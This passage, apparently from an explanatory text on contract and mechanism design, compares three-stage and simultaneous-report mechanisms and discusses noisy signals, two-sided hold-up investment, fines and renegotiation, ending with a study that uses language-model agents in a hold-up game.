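Moving from the three-stage design to simultaneous reports changes the timing, removes the seller's decision to challenge, ties the chance of a dispute after an honest report to the chance after a lie, and often changes the fines as well. Comparing the two mechanisms as a whole therefore cannot show which of these changes makes people honest.

Shorter reasoning is an unlikely explanation, because a buyer with a good worth 14 needs the same three steps in either mechanism. A buyer who skips those steps and treats the seller's behaviour as a coin toss will lie in both. In the three-stage mechanism, such a buyer earns 1.50 on average by lying and 0 by being honest. With simultaneous reports and a fine of 20, the buyer loses 4 on average by lying and 6 by being honest.

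The simultaneous report mechanism makes the seller's task easier, because the seller reports before a lie can come as a surprise. This is one reason for the robustness to many ways of reasoning and behavioural assumptions that Chen and colleagues emphasise in their mechanisms. But sellers in Aghion and colleagues' experiment already challenged 93 per cent of lies, so improving sellers' reasoning would have made little difference there.

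Another possible explanation is a preference for honesty, which Holden and colleagues rely on in their simple mechanisms. This preference could increase honest reports in any mechanism, so it cannot explain why the simultaneous report mechanism does better than others unless the others give people stronger reasons to lie, which the preference fails to outweigh.

Three variations would separate the causes:

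- Show the seller the buyer's report before the seller writes, and keep all payments the same. A rise in lying would measure the effect of timing, including the power of a visible lie to intimidate the seller.
- Let a computer choose the better option for the buyer after a dispute. This removes revenge and mistakes from the last stage, so any lies that remain come from misplaced beliefs about the seller's report.
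- Pay buyers for accurate predictions of the seller's report. If honest buyers predict honest sellers and lying buyers do not, beliefs explain the difference between them better than character does.

### Noisy information

In theory, the mechanism is robust to small doubts when each party's information is mainly about that party's own preferences. Whether an experiment with noisy signals meets this condition depends on how the errors arise.

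Aghion and colleagues gave buyer and seller equally reliable signals of whether a good was worth 70 or 20. Suppose an experimenter does the same with simultaneous reports. A buyer who learns that the seller saw the opposite signal should think the good is worth 45 on average, whichever signal the buyer saw. Buyers who saw "high" and buyers who saw "low" then have the same preferences, so no test pair can separate them, and the last choice is no evidence of who was right.

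A buyer who trusts the seller's report also gives the seller a way to cheat. Suppose the test price is 30 and both parties saw "low". If the seller writes "high", the buyer revises their estimate of the value to 45 and buys, and the seller collects the price and the reward.

When signals are noisy, buyers who trust their own signal more than the seller's report would still choose as the designer intends. The mechanism can therefore work because people do not fully learn from each other. If the buyer's signal really is much more reliable than the seller's, the buyer would choose as intended even without this bias, and good results would support the theory more directly.

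### Investment by both parties

When the parties settle the price only after delivery, the seller has a weak incentive to take care. Economists call this a *hold-up problem*. In a *two-sided* hold-up problem, both parties invest. Suppose the seller can again spend 3 on care to raise the good's value from 10 to 14, and the buyer can spend 1.50 on better instructions to lower the seller's cost of supplying the good from 5 to 3. Both investments are worthwhile, since they add 4 and 2 to the gains from trade.

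If the parties bargain afterwards and split the gains equally, the seller gets back only 2 from investing and the buyer only 1, so neither invests and the pair earns 10 − 5 = 5. If both had invested, the pair would have earned 14 − 3 − 4.50 = 6.50.

A contract can give each party the whole return by setting the price at the value plus the cost, minus 8:

| Who invests | Value, cost | Price | Buyer's gain from the trade | Seller's gain from the trade |
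|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 14, 3 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| seller only | 14, 5 | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| buyer only | 10, 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| neither | 10, 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The seller's care always raises the seller's gain by 4, and the buyer's preparation always raises the buyer's gain by 2, so both invest. After paying for the investments, the buyer keeps 3.50 and the seller 3, compared with 2.50 each under bargaining.

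This contract needs the general mechanism because the buyer would like to understate the value and the seller to overstate the cost. If each investment raised only the investor's own gains, for instance if the buyer spent money to make better use of the good, a fixed price would be enough.

Good investment also requires a highly accurate price. Suppose the price reflects each investment correctly a share g of the time, and otherwise moves as if the party had made the opposite choice. The seller's return on care is then 4(2g − 1), which covers the cost of 3 only if g is at least 87.5 per cent. The same threshold applies to the buyer. Both parties must also expect this accuracy before they invest. Chen and colleagues' result on investment is therefore a stronger test than a count of honest reports, because both parties risked money on the later reports being right.

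### Choosing to use the mechanism

People's willingness to use the mechanism matters because parties to a real contract can leave it out. In the example with two investments, the contract adds 1.50 to the pair's joint earnings. Under the general rules, the buyer's options can differ in worth by up to 10, so the designer could set fines of 22 for a dispute about the value and 11 for a dispute about the cost.

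An exposed lie about a high value transfers 22 from the buyer to the seller, so their joint earnings don't change. If the seller makes an honest mistake about a high value, 44 goes to a third party. If sellers made this mistake in more than about 3.4 per cent of trades, the losses would exceed the gains from the contract, even if nobody lied.

The choice also depends on how the gains are divided. In one version of Fehr and colleagues' experiment, the three-stage mechanism raised joint earnings but left buyers worse off. A designer can prevent this by adjusting the constant in the price (8 above). Raising it by 1 moves 1 from the seller to the buyer without changing either party's incentive to invest.

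Participants' willingness to use the mechanism is good evidence that they do not find the fines prohibitive at laboratory stakes. An experimenter can deduct a fine from a participant's earnings, but a firm would have to deposit the money in advance or rely on a court to collect it.

### More values, larger groups and renegotiation

Revenge becomes cheaper when there are more possible values. In the version of the trade with three values and a random price between 0 and 20, suppose the seller correctly reports 14 and a dispute follows. A buyer who then states 12 instead of 14 loses only 0.10, while the seller loses 41.30, mostly because the reward of 20 becomes a fine of 20. The buyer gives up about 0.002 for each 1 taken from the seller, far less than people seem willing to pay for revenge. Good results with a few widely spaced values would therefore be weak evidence of how the mechanism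 would perform in a contract with many close ones.

The chain of reasoning also gets longer, and the fines larger, as the group grows. The mechanism's success with pairs does not show that people in a group of ten would follow the longer reasoning, or trust the other nine to follow it.

*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) studies the hold-up problem under renegotiation, with language models in place of people. A seller can spend 8 to adapt a unit, which raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. The unit is worth nothing to anyone else. These numbers come from an earlier experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz. The study tests option contracts, but its game shows what the simultaneous report mechanism would need to work in this setting.

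Without a contract, the buyer makes the only offer, and a seller who cares only about money accepts 0 or 1, so the seller does not adapt. An option to buy at 15 solves the problem, because the buyer uses it only if the unit is worth 22, and the seller then earns 15 − 8 = 7. But if the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, theory predicts that the buyer will again offer 0 or 1 and the seller will not adapt.

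The same freedom to reopen the sale would defeat the simultaneous report mechanism. A buyer who took the half chance and didn't get the unit could then buy it from the seller for almost nothing, so the half chance would be worth nearly 22 to one type of buyer and nearly 10 to the other. Every option would in effect give the buyer the unit. Both types would therefore rank options only by what they paid, and no test pair could separate them, however large the fines. To avoid this, the parties would have to commit not to reopen the sale, or the seller would need enough bargaining power to make losing the half chance costly for the buyer.
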